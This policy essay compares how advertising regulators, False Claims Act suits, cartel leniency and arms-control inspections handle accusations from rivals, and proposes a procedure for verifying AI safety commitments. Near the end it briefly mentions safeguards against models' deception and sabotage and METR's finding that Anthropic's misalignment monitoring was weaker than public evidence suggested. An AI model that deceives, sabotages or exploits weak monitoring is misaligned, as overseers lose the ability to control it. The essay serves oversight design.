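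The five failed challenges show why an accuser's record is a poor guide to whether its next accusation is valid. GuruNanda, a small oral care company, brought three of them, all against Procter & Gamble's Crest products. A fourth GuruNanda challenge to Crest partly succeeded, and two against Oral Essentials, which had itself won a challenge against GuruNanda, led to changes in the advertising. A verifier that ignored GuruNanda after its defeats would have missed some valid complaints.

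Few companies dispute the results. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that companies appealed 8 per cent of cases that year, down from 13 per cent in 2023. The review board heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld NAD in all of them.

Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General* cites a reported compliance rate of 97 per cent. The 2025 figures look weaker, since about one in eleven competitor matters ended in a referral, though some of those advertisers had refused to take part. An advertiser may also agree to comply and then fail to do so. Kelley Drye's *How Long Do You Have to Comply with an NAD Decision?* describes one such case. In August 2024 NAD recommended that ASO stop claiming that some of its bandages made wounds heal twice as fast, and ASO agreed. The following January the challenger, Johnson & Johnson's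 consumer business, still found the claim on packages and retailers' websites. NAD found that ASO had not done enough, and the matter ended in a referral. NAD could hardly have checked every shop itself, so it helped that a competitor was already monitoring the product.

The threat of referral has some effect on advertisers. In an article by one of NAD's lawyers, BBB National Programs counted 19 referrals that the FTC closed in 2017 and 2018. The FTC took no action on four. In nine, the advertiser changed or dropped its claims, and in four it went back to NAD. In the other two, the FTC investigated but took no further action. An FTC official told NAD's 2025 conference that the agency would keep accepting referrals, according to GALA's *Inside NAD 2025*.

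### AT&T's advertisement about T-Mobile

A dispute in late 2025 showed how weak NAD's limits on publicity are. AT&T launched a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson held up a mock tabloid calling T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads". According to the small print, the claim was based on challenges that competitors had brought since 2022. T-Mobile replied that AT&T had filed most of them, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*. A company can evidently make a rival the most challenged advertiser by repeatedly filing complaints itself.

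AT&T's press release had a better statistic: NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. A neutral body made those decisions, but the total still depends partly on how many advertisements competitors paid to challenge. NAD had also ruled against AT&T twice that September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025).

NAD ordered AT&T to withdraw the commercial the day after it appeared. AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything that bound it to NAD's rules. T-Mobile then declined to take part in AT&T's next challenge, over its 5G network, because it no longer trusted that its data would stay confidential. On 10 December, NAD announced that it would refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission as a result (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). Eight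 days later, NAD withdrew its demand, saying that the commercial relied on published information and did not break the rules. AT&T dropped its suit.

T-Mobile's spokesperson suggested that AT&T had threatened to overwhelm a small nonprofit with litigation. T-Mobile had its own reasons for saying this, but NAD reversed its position within two months of being sued. A voluntary body that handles AI developers' complaints would face companies at least as rich as AT&T. It would need each of them to sign its confidentiality rules before it received any complaints.

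### Suing a rival on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act lets a private party sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The company owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Many of these private plaintiffs, known as relators, are employees, but competitors can sue too.

A relator files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the accused company, and gives the government a written account of the evidence. The government has 60 days to investigate but often obtains extensions that last for years. A competitor therefore gets no immediate publicity from filing, and the accused company has less opportunity to destroy evidence or retaliate against a source.

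The government can then take over the case or leave the relator to pursue it alone. The relator normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. The government may also have the case dismissed over the relator's objection. Sidley's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari to Resolve Circuit Split on the Government's Authority* (2022) described courts' disagreement about how freely it could do so. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must join the case before seeking dismissal, but can join even if it initially declined. The Court also ruled that judges should grant nearly all of these dismissal requests.

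Federal courts also require anyone alleging fraud to describe it in detail, usually including who did what, when, where and how. This rule stops plaintiffs from making a vague accusation and hoping to find proof in the defendant's files, but it can also defeat people who know a lot about the alleged fraud. In a suit against the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, the relator alleged a scheme to bill public insurers for unnecessary tests. Lower courts dismissed the suit as too vague, according to *U.S. High Court Won't Review FCA Suit Against Quest Alleging Fraudulent Testing* (Mealey's, 2026). She asked the Supreme Court whether detailed first-hand knowledge of a scheme was enough, or whether a relator must also know directly of false bills reaching the government (*United States and Georgia, ex rel. Senters v. Quest Diagnostics Inc*, SCOTUSblog, 2026), but the Court declined the case in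 March 2026. A competitor has even more trouble meeting the stricter standard because it seldom sees a rival's invoices.

### Island Industries and Sigma

Island Industries succeeded partly because much of its case did not depend on secrets. Between 2010 and 2018, its competitor Sigma imported Chinese welded outlets, which connect fire sprinklers to pipes. In 1992, the United States had imposed an extra duty on certain Chinese pipe fittings to counter unfairly low prices. Island's law firm, Mayer Brown, put the rate at 182.9 per cent. Sigma declared that it did not owe this duty.

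Island sued in 2017. The appeals court's opinion, *Island Industries, Inc. v. Sigma Corporation* (Friedland, 2025), reports that Sigma called the products "welded outlets" on its website and in its catalogue but "steel couplings" on its customs forms. A 1992 government ruling had found that a similar duty applied to nearly identical fittings from Taiwan. Island argued that Sigma could easily have found the ruling and had not taken basic steps to check what it owed.

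Sigma responded by asking the Department of Commerce to rule that its outlets were exempt. Commerce ruled against Sigma, and did so again after a trade court demanded a fuller explanation. Two courts upheld the second ruling. An agency with no commercial stake in the dispute had therefore confirmed the most important part of Island's accusation. The jury still had to decide whether Sigma had acted knowingly, which under the Act includes reckless disregard for the truth.

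The jury found for Island in 2021 and put the loss at more than $8 million, which was trebled to about $24 million in damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in June 2025. On 21 August it amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case. Three other importers that Island had sued settled, and two went bankrupt.

Island stood to receive up to about $7 million from the verdict and to compete with a rival that could no longer avoid the duty, but these motives had no bearing on whether Sigma's forms were false. The government's decision not to take over the case was also a poor guide to the case's strength, because the government later filed a brief supporting Island, according to Mark A. Strauss Law's *9th Circ. Appeal Highlights FCA Safeco Defense Controversy*.

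The ruling allows relators to bring customs cases in ordinary federal courts, although the government must bring its own in a specialised trade court. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Exempts Relators from Ban on Customs-Based FCA Actions* (2025) warned that plaintiffs might exploit the difference. The firm's lawyers had filed a brief in the case for two business groups, but the concern is reasonable, since choosing the court can give a plaintiff a big advantage.

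Opponents have also argued that private suits under the Act are unconstitutional. In May 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a $193 million judgment against Eli Lilly, which had made that argument (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review $193M False Claims Judgment For Qui Tam Relator*, 2026). On 1 September the Eleventh Circuit vacated a Florida judge's ruling that such suits violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officials (Littler, *Don't Close the Compliance Manual Yet*, 2026). The court did not decide other constitutional objections, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *11th Circ. FCA Qui Tam Revival Queues Up Next Challenges* expected an appeal to the Supreme Court.

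### The first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Everyone who knows about the agreement usually profits from it, so authorities offer leniency to a member that reports it. In the United States, the first company to confess and cooperate can avoid criminal prosecution for itself and its cooperating employees. In the European Union, the first can avoid the whole fine, and later ones can have theirs reduced by up to half. A company can reserve its place in the queue while it gathers evidence.

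Leniency can spare a company a very large fine. In 2016, the European Commission fined four truck makers a total of about €2.9 billion for taking part in a cartel. MAN, which also belonged to the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed it.

An accusation is more credible when the accuser also confesses, because confessing is risky. A company that admits fixing prices exposes itself to lawsuits from its customers, and often to investigations in countries where it has no immunity. An innocent company would be foolish to take those risks just to hurt a rival. The confessing company also took part in the meetings it describes, so it can supply emails, dates and witnesses. If it lies or holds something back, it can lose its immunity after admitting guilt.

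A company's admission that it joined a cartel is better evidence about that company than about anyone else. The company has to name other members, and it may exaggerate how long they took part. American rules deny leniency to a company that coerced the others or clearly led them, which gives an applicant a reason to portray another member as the leader.

The Virgin Atlantic and British Airways case shows the danger of relying on the confessing company. In 2006 Virgin told the authorities that it had colluded with British Airways, its bitter rival, over fuel surcharges on long-haul flights, and it received immunity. British Airways admitted the collusion and eventually paid £58.5 million in Britain. British authorities also prosecuted four current and former British Airways executives, but the trial collapsed in 2010 after about 70,000 Virgin emails that prosecutors had not reviewed came to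 light. Defence lawyers argued that the regulator had left too much of the search to Virgin. British Airways' admission supported the basic accusation, but the case against the executives needed an investigation that Virgin did not control.

Evidence on leniency as a whole is fairly encouraging. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller found that discoveries of American cartels rose just after a 1993 reform made leniency more generous, then fell below their earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones.

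Companies can also use the threat of reporting to discipline one another. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues let participants in a laboratory market form cartels and report them. Some participants reported partners who had undercut the agreed price, even when they had to pay a fine themselves. Leniency led to fewer cartels, but those that survived were more stable, apparently because members expected to do worse after a breakdown. When the researchers paid a reward for reporting, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

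Leniency could encourage AI developers to come forward when two of them each know the other is cutting corners. It is best suited to joint breaches, such as two companies secretly agreeing to ignore a shared commitment to pause training. It is less useful when a developer skips a test on its own, because that developer has no accomplice to report.

### Comparing the filters

| | National Advertising Division | False Claims Act | Cartel leniency |
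|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to file | $8,400 to $82,950, depending on revenue and type of case | A small court fee, then possibly years of legal bills | No large fee, but the company admits guilt and faces damages claims |
| Evidence required | The challenger identifies the claims; the advertiser must support them | Detailed allegations of fraud, then proof at trial | A confession, with documents and witnesses against the others |
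| Secrecy | Confidential until the decision; the advertiser can hide trade secrets from the challenger | Sealed while the government investigates | Confidential at first; EU courts cannot order disclosure of leniency statements to claimants |
| Penalty for abuse | Loss of the fee; NAD may drop the case if a party publicises it | The relator may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass | Loss of immunity; possible prosecution for false statements |
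| Who decides | NAD's staff, then a review panel | A judge or jury; the government can take over or seek dismissal | The competition authority, subject to the courts |

NAD has the weakest penalty for a bad complaint, yet few of its challenges fail completely. This may be because competitors cannot publicise a case and must show the target all their evidence, so they gain little from a challenge that fails. AI developers that accuse each other in the press face neither restriction.

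All three systems also have a standard that predates the accusation. Advertisers need support for their claims, importers must describe goods truthfully, and competitors may not fix prices. Voluntary AI commitments, by contrast, are often too vague to settle whether a developer broke them. NAD could consider a specific safety claim on an AI company's sales page, and in 2025 it reviewed claims about Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features on its own initiative. But its 2025 case list includes no challenge by one leading AI developer against another, and a safety framework that isn't used in marketing may not count as advertising.

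The False Claims Act would help only if a breach cheated the federal government, for instance if a developer falsely certified its safety testing to win a defence contract. Leniency for developers that confess would work only with much larger penalties than the state AI laws provide, because a confession could also give customers and investors grounds to sue.

These systems also give accusers a decision-maker with a defined job. NAD has to respond to a challenge, a court has to rule on a relator's case unless the parties settle or the relator drops it, and competition authorities can search offices and compel testimony. The state attorneys general who enforce the new AI laws also have legal powers, but they don't have to respond to a competitor that reports a skipped test.

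## Accusations between states under arms control treaties

The attorneys general who enforce the new AI laws can ignore a competitor's report, but inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention must act when one government formally requests an inspection of another. An elected council can stop them only by a large majority within 12 hours. No government is known to have used this procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more practical experience with such accusations because it accepts intelligence from governments about their rivals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and accusations by Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022 ended without an agreed finding.

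### A challenge inspection, step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects sites that governments have declared. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, declared or not, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The requesting state should first try to settle its doubts by asking the accused state for an explanation, but this step is not mandatory. If asked, the accused state must respond within 10 days.

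*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts worked through an invented case. In it, the United States suspected a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex. An American doctor had met a worker who said the complex was making them, but she did not know his name. American intelligence had also intercepted a phone call about shortages of a nerve agent ingredient and seen unusual activity at night in infrared images.

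The accuser's request must identify the site and the treaty provisions at issue, and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The word "appropriate" lets the accuser leave out some details to protect its sources. In the workshop's scenario, the American request listed the suspected violations but did not mention the doctor or the phone call.

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so the accused cannot delay the inspection by prolonging the debate. Stopping it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other 39 members do not vote to stop it, so the accuser needs little support.

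Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the OPCW's Director-General picks the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of the accusing or accused state. The accused state learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the team lands. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours of the landing, it must let the inspectors in. They then have 84 hours to inspect, unless the accused state agrees to more.

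A violator could remove small items in that time, especially because inspectors may not search people or their private cars on the way out. A longer warning gives a violator time to remove more. In August 2025, Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit, which was not a challenge inspection, until late January 2026. The cylinders were gone by then, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

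Inside the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. The accused state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. To protect an innocent factory's recipes, it may limit laboratory tests to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. But if it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the accusation. British officials who ran practice inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access.

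The accuser may ask to send an observer, whom the inspectors must keep informed. The accused can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. The accused also sees a draft of the report and can ask the OPCW to leave out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW keeps the detailed evidence.

The Council finally considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it did, the Council must consider making the accuser pay some of the inspection's costs. The treaty does not treat every mistaken accusation as abuse, so a government with reasonable grounds should be safe from this penalty. But paying those costs is a mild punishment for a government that wanted to embarrass an enemy.

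### Why governments have not used it

No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention from the time it took effect in 1997 to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There is no sign of a request since.

Tucker listed three considerations that would affect any request for an inspection: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. A government can avoid all three problems by making its accusation in a speech. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without asking for an inspection, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. An inspection that found nothing would also help a guilty state that had hidden its weapons well.

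Governments have used less confrontational procedures instead. The OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and these are less confrontational because the host usually invites them. In February 2026 five European states announced that a toxin had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In March they asked Russia for clarification under Article IX, and Russia replied eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

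*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after an attack in Douma. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, the previous November and reported no prohibited activity. An inspection could have tested the allies' claims about that site, but it would not have achieved their other aim, to punish the attack.

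Sudan is a current example. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Middle Eastern security officials supplied them, so the documents could have come from a government with its own interests in Sudan's war. Separately, former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses and found credible evidence of exposure to toxic chemicals, but not enough to prove that anyone had used chemical weapons. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reported that Sudan denies using them.

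The OPCW's staff cannot investigate Sudan on their own initiative. In March the Director-General said they had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. In November the new Director-General offered Sudan technical help and asked governments with information to share it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Several kinds of evidence now support the same conclusion, but no government has taken the step that would oblige Sudan to admit inspectors.

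An inspection request could also run into practical problems. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not said where an inspection team could enter the country. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid what it owed (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The United States often accuses other states, so inspectors can depend on a frequent accuser for money even if they are neutral.

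The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though this effect would be hard to detect. But the absence of requests is not evidence that states are complying. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW has since concluded that the country's former government hid the extent of its chemical weapons programme.

### How the IAEA uses governments' intelligence

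The IAEA relied mainly on states' own declarations until 1991, when Iraq, which it had been inspecting, was found to have a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency's board then affirmed the agency's right to inspect undeclared sites, and its staff began to use more intelligence from governments. Staff compare this intelligence with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and scientific publications.

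The agency's own samples from North Korea suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images then pointed to two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared production. In 1993, North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them and complained that the agency was using a hostile state's intelligence. The samples weakened that objection because the agency's suspicion did not rest on the American images alone.

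The agency has also caught a forgery. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that purported to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The finding did not stop the United States and its allies from invading Iraq less than two weeks later.

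### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that they said came from an Iranian laptop. The documents described a small project to process uranium, tests of high explosives, and work to fit a new payload inside a missile's nose cone. Together, these looked like parts of a nuclear weapons programme. Other governments later supplied information, and the agency eventually held more than a thousand pages.

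Iran called the documents forgeries. It objected that much of the material existed only in electronic form, which is easy to fabricate, and that documents on a secret military project lacked the expected security markings. It also complained that it could not examine copies, because the governments that supplied some of the documents would not let the agency hand them over. This complaint was reasonable because an innocent state needs to see a forgery to show what is wrong with it. The agency itself urged those governments to let it share more.

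But in 2008 Iran accepted that some of the facts in the documents were accurate and said that the work was for civilian or conventional military purposes. Part of the dispute then shifted from whether the activities had happened to what they were for.

The agency's staff checked whether the technical details, people, organisations and dates were consistent across sources. They also interviewed a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran, and studied the country's attempts to buy equipment. In November 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible". It had come from more than ten governments, the agency's own work and Iran itself. The governments may not have been independent sources, because intelligence services share material, so the agency's own findings and Iran's admissions were more valuable than another government's file would have been.

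In July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to a timetable for answering the agency's remaining questions. One concerned a building at the Parchin military site, where the agency suspected Iran had tested explosives. Iran had altered the site extensively since 2012, which the agency said had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The agency found no explosives chamber, but satellite images and samples did not support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals.

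The agency's final assessment, published that December, concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills and capabilities, and it had no credible signs of such work after 2009. Iran continued to deny that it had sought a bomb, but the agency's board, which included the United States, unanimously closed the matter.

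The agency assessed the evidence as a whole, without declaring every document genuine. It concluded that the evidence supported more than Iran admitted but less than the most alarming accusations. Much of the best evidence on Iran has come from its enemies. Israel, for example, took a large archive from Tehran in 2018, and inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared.

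### Two complaints without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can call a meeting to discuss a suspected violation, or complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty has no organisation that can inspect sites. The UN Secretary-General can arrange an investigation of a reported biological attack, but not of a laboratory accused only of developing weapons.

Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack on its crops. In October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American crop-spraying plane release something as it flew over the island. In December Cuba found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages vegetables. The United States confirmed the flight but said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to the airliner. The insect was already spreading in the Caribbean, so it could have reached Cuba on its own.

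The treaty's members met in Geneva in August 1997, ten months after the flight. Both countries presented their evidence, and other governments later sent written opinions. Most of these governments saw no proven link between the plane and the insects. In December the British chairman reported that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. No neutral party had examined the plane or taken samples at a time when doing so might have settled the question.

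Russia made its accusation publicly in March 2022, within weeks of invading Ukraine, and formally requested a meeting of the treaty's members in June. It claimed that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and cited documents its forces had obtained. The United States had openly funded laboratories there for years, and said it did so to secure dangerous germs and detect disease. As with Microsoft's payments to its defenders, evidence of funding did not prove the more serious charge, in this case that the work was military.

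Members met that September. Many governments said that the United States and Ukraine had answered the questions, but Russia and a few others disagreed, so the meeting lacked the consensus it needed to reach a conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The United States could have vetoed the proposal even if more members had supported it.

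### What made the difference

| | Iran's alleged weapons studies | Cuba's complaint | Russia's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined the evidence | IAEA staff | Other governments, from papers | Other governments, from papers |
| Sources | More than ten governments, the agency's own work and Iran | Mainly Cuba, with the United States confirming the flight | Mainly Russia, with the United States confirming the funding |
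| Protection of secrets | Agency kept files confidential; suppliers limited what Iran saw | No inspection procedure to provide it | No inspection procedure to provide it |
| Cost for a false accusation | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty |
| Outcome | Assessment by the agency; board closed the matter | No definitive conclusion | No consensus; Security Council rejected an investigation |

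Independent inspectors probably mattered most, because they could seek new evidence, while the governments in Geneva could only argue over what the two sides had brought. Confidentiality helped the agency obtain intelligence but made the evidence harder for Iran to answer.

Penalties for abuse cannot explain the difference, because none of the three accusers faced a set penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes one, but nobody has tested it. It might discourage frivolous inspection requests, or it might give states another reason not to make honest ones.

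Power also affected the outcomes. Iran was under heavy sanctions in 2015 and could win relief by cooperating. Cuba and Russia accused the United States, which had no similar need to open its facilities and held a veto in the Security Council. Inspectors might not have settled either complaint if the United States had refused them entry.

### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

Some draft treaties on AI borrow from these procedures, but AI developers differ from states, and only some of the differences help a verifier. A court can order a company to produce records and make its staff testify, as happened to Uber and OpenAI, but nobody can easily do that to a government. Company employees can also report to officials with some legal protection, while a source who passes weapons secrets to a foreign power may face execution.

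Most of the OPCW's 193 members have no stake in a particular accusation, so the Council can exclude the two sides and still have dozens of voters. A council of leading AI developers, by contrast, would consist almost entirely of the accused's competitors. An observer from the accusing company would also be more dangerous than one from an accusing state, because a competitor could use almost anything it learned about training methods.

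Chemical inspectors look for substances that can leave traces for years, and a laboratory can report that a banned chemical is present without revealing anything else. A developer can delete a test log in seconds, so a 108-hour wait would be far too long unless someone had already secured a copy. The log might also contain methods the developer is entitled to keep secret.

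## How an AI verification body could handle a rival's accusation

An AI developer that accuses a competitor of breaking a safety commitment has no neutral party to take the accusation to except officials, who are free to ignore it. Researchers have designed ways to verify such commitments, and developers have let outsiders test their models and have once tested each other's. Most of this work is about finding breaches, but a verifier that accepted reports from rivals would also need rules on payment, shared sources and deliberate lies.

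### What existing proposals cover

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways states could check one another's large AI projects. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Much of the hardware does not exist yet, so the other three methods could start sooner. A large AI project typically involves hundreds of employees, and a developer that cheats has to keep everyone who knows about the breach quiet.

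Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each would want to. But a government that wants to catch a rival may also want to invent a violation, and outsiders find intelligence hard to verify. In a footnote on fake allegations, Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers only when someone can independently confirm what they report. This would remove an employee's financial reason to lie, but it would do little about a competitor, which profits from the damage to its rival and does not need the reward.

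Beri and Baker studied how to attract whistleblowers but deliberately did not cover how to process their tips. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. Famous cases probably understate the demand for anonymity, since people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. Most of the 30 suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 per cent suffered career harm. Many seemed to have both a grudge and a moral motive, so a verifier that turned such people away would lose good reports. Beri and Baker favour large rewards, but perhaps not for people such as auditors, who already have strong reasons to report, and a rival developer has even stronger reasons.

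*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Whistleblowers and challenge inspections would help the coalition find hidden AI chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement, so the council would have no neutral member if one accused the other.

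The draft would also restrict AI research, which is harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have made about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models with fewer than eight high-end chips. An accusation of secret research would therefore depend mainly on witnesses, whereas a large training run leaves evidence such as power bills and equipment orders. The paper lists 28 ways to check for banned research, including international search warrants and compliance statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions. Its entry on whistleblowers covers secure channels, rewards and asylum, but not how to test what they report.

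*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share their own risk assessments, incidents and near misses with the government and with each other. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' reports. If a developer had itself seen an incident that a competitor's report left out, it could tell a verifier without needing a leak.

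### What developers and watchdogs have tried

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept errors down but made the models less useful. The praise is more credible than the criticism because praising a rival went against the tester's interest.

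Rivals can evidently examine each other's products without a public fight. But this exercise could not have exposed most broken safety commitments, because a tester that can only send questions to a released model cannot tell whether the model's developer skipped an internal test or hid a training run. The access also depended on goodwill. That summer, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and withdrew OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, although Anthropic said safety testing could continue.

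In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. This helps a developer fix a weakness that a competitor has found. But the arrangement is not a complaints system, and the forum would be poorly placed to judge a member because it depends on its members.

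The Midas Project's February 2026 allegation against OpenAI was specific enough for a verifier to investigate, though it did not come from a rival. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against behaviour such as deception and sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have applied them. OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

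A verifier would have had to decide what the framework required before looking at any test results. If high cybersecurity risk alone triggered the safeguards, their absence would have established a breach. If the model also had to be able to work independently, the verifier would have needed to see the indirect tests that OpenAI relied on and the advice of its internal safety group. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report for the same model. That interpretation would have deserved more weight if OpenAI had published it before having a model to release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public had no official ruling on which interpretation was correct.

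METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had access to confidential material that no rival could expect to see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They read the internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned this without seeing the examples. A verifier could likewise report what it concluded from confidential logs without releasing them.

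It would need better terms, though. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, although it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own account. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. Anthropic supplied extensive private data and could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

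Competitors have also accepted the same outside assessor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

### A procedure in eight steps

Suppose the leading developers sign an agreement that requires them to keep certain records and to show them to a verifier during an investigation. The verifier could then handle a rival's accusation like this:

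1. The rival files under its own name. It discloses what it stands to gain, how it got the information, and any money, job or legal help that it has given or offered the source.
2. The insider speaks directly to the verifier, and the rival takes no part. A go-between can make an account stronger than the witness would, as Richard Jacobs's lawyer did at Uber.
3. The verifier turns the accusation into a claim it can check. The claim names the commitment, the conduct, the approximate dates and at least one record that should exist if the claim is true.
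4. The verifier asks every source how they know, and traces each account back to someone who saw the event or the document. Two accounts that lead back to one memo count as one.
5. The verifier has copies of the relevant records secured, and only then tells the accused developer about the claim. The developer replies in confidence, and the rival does not see the reply.
6. The verifier inspects logs or runs tests, using records from more than one system where it can.
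7. The verifier publishes a graded finding, without trade secrets or anything that identifies the insider.
8. The verifier penalises an accuser only if it proves that the accuser knew the claim was false or deliberately hid a payment.

The insider's channel needs physical protection because an employer may monitor its employees' computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that many employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, all for the same length of time, so that a long visit does not give a whistleblower away. An employee could read the company's declarations there on a computer whose screen nobody else can see. The verifier would compare a digital fingerprint of those files with the company's declarations elsewhere, to check that employees had not received a different version. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions in advance, to keep the visits from being used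 to extract trade secrets.

Reporting to the verifier also needs legal protection. American trade secret law protects confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not to a private verifier. Either the developers would have to promise in the agreement not to sue or punish employees who report to the verifier, or a government would have to run the verifier.

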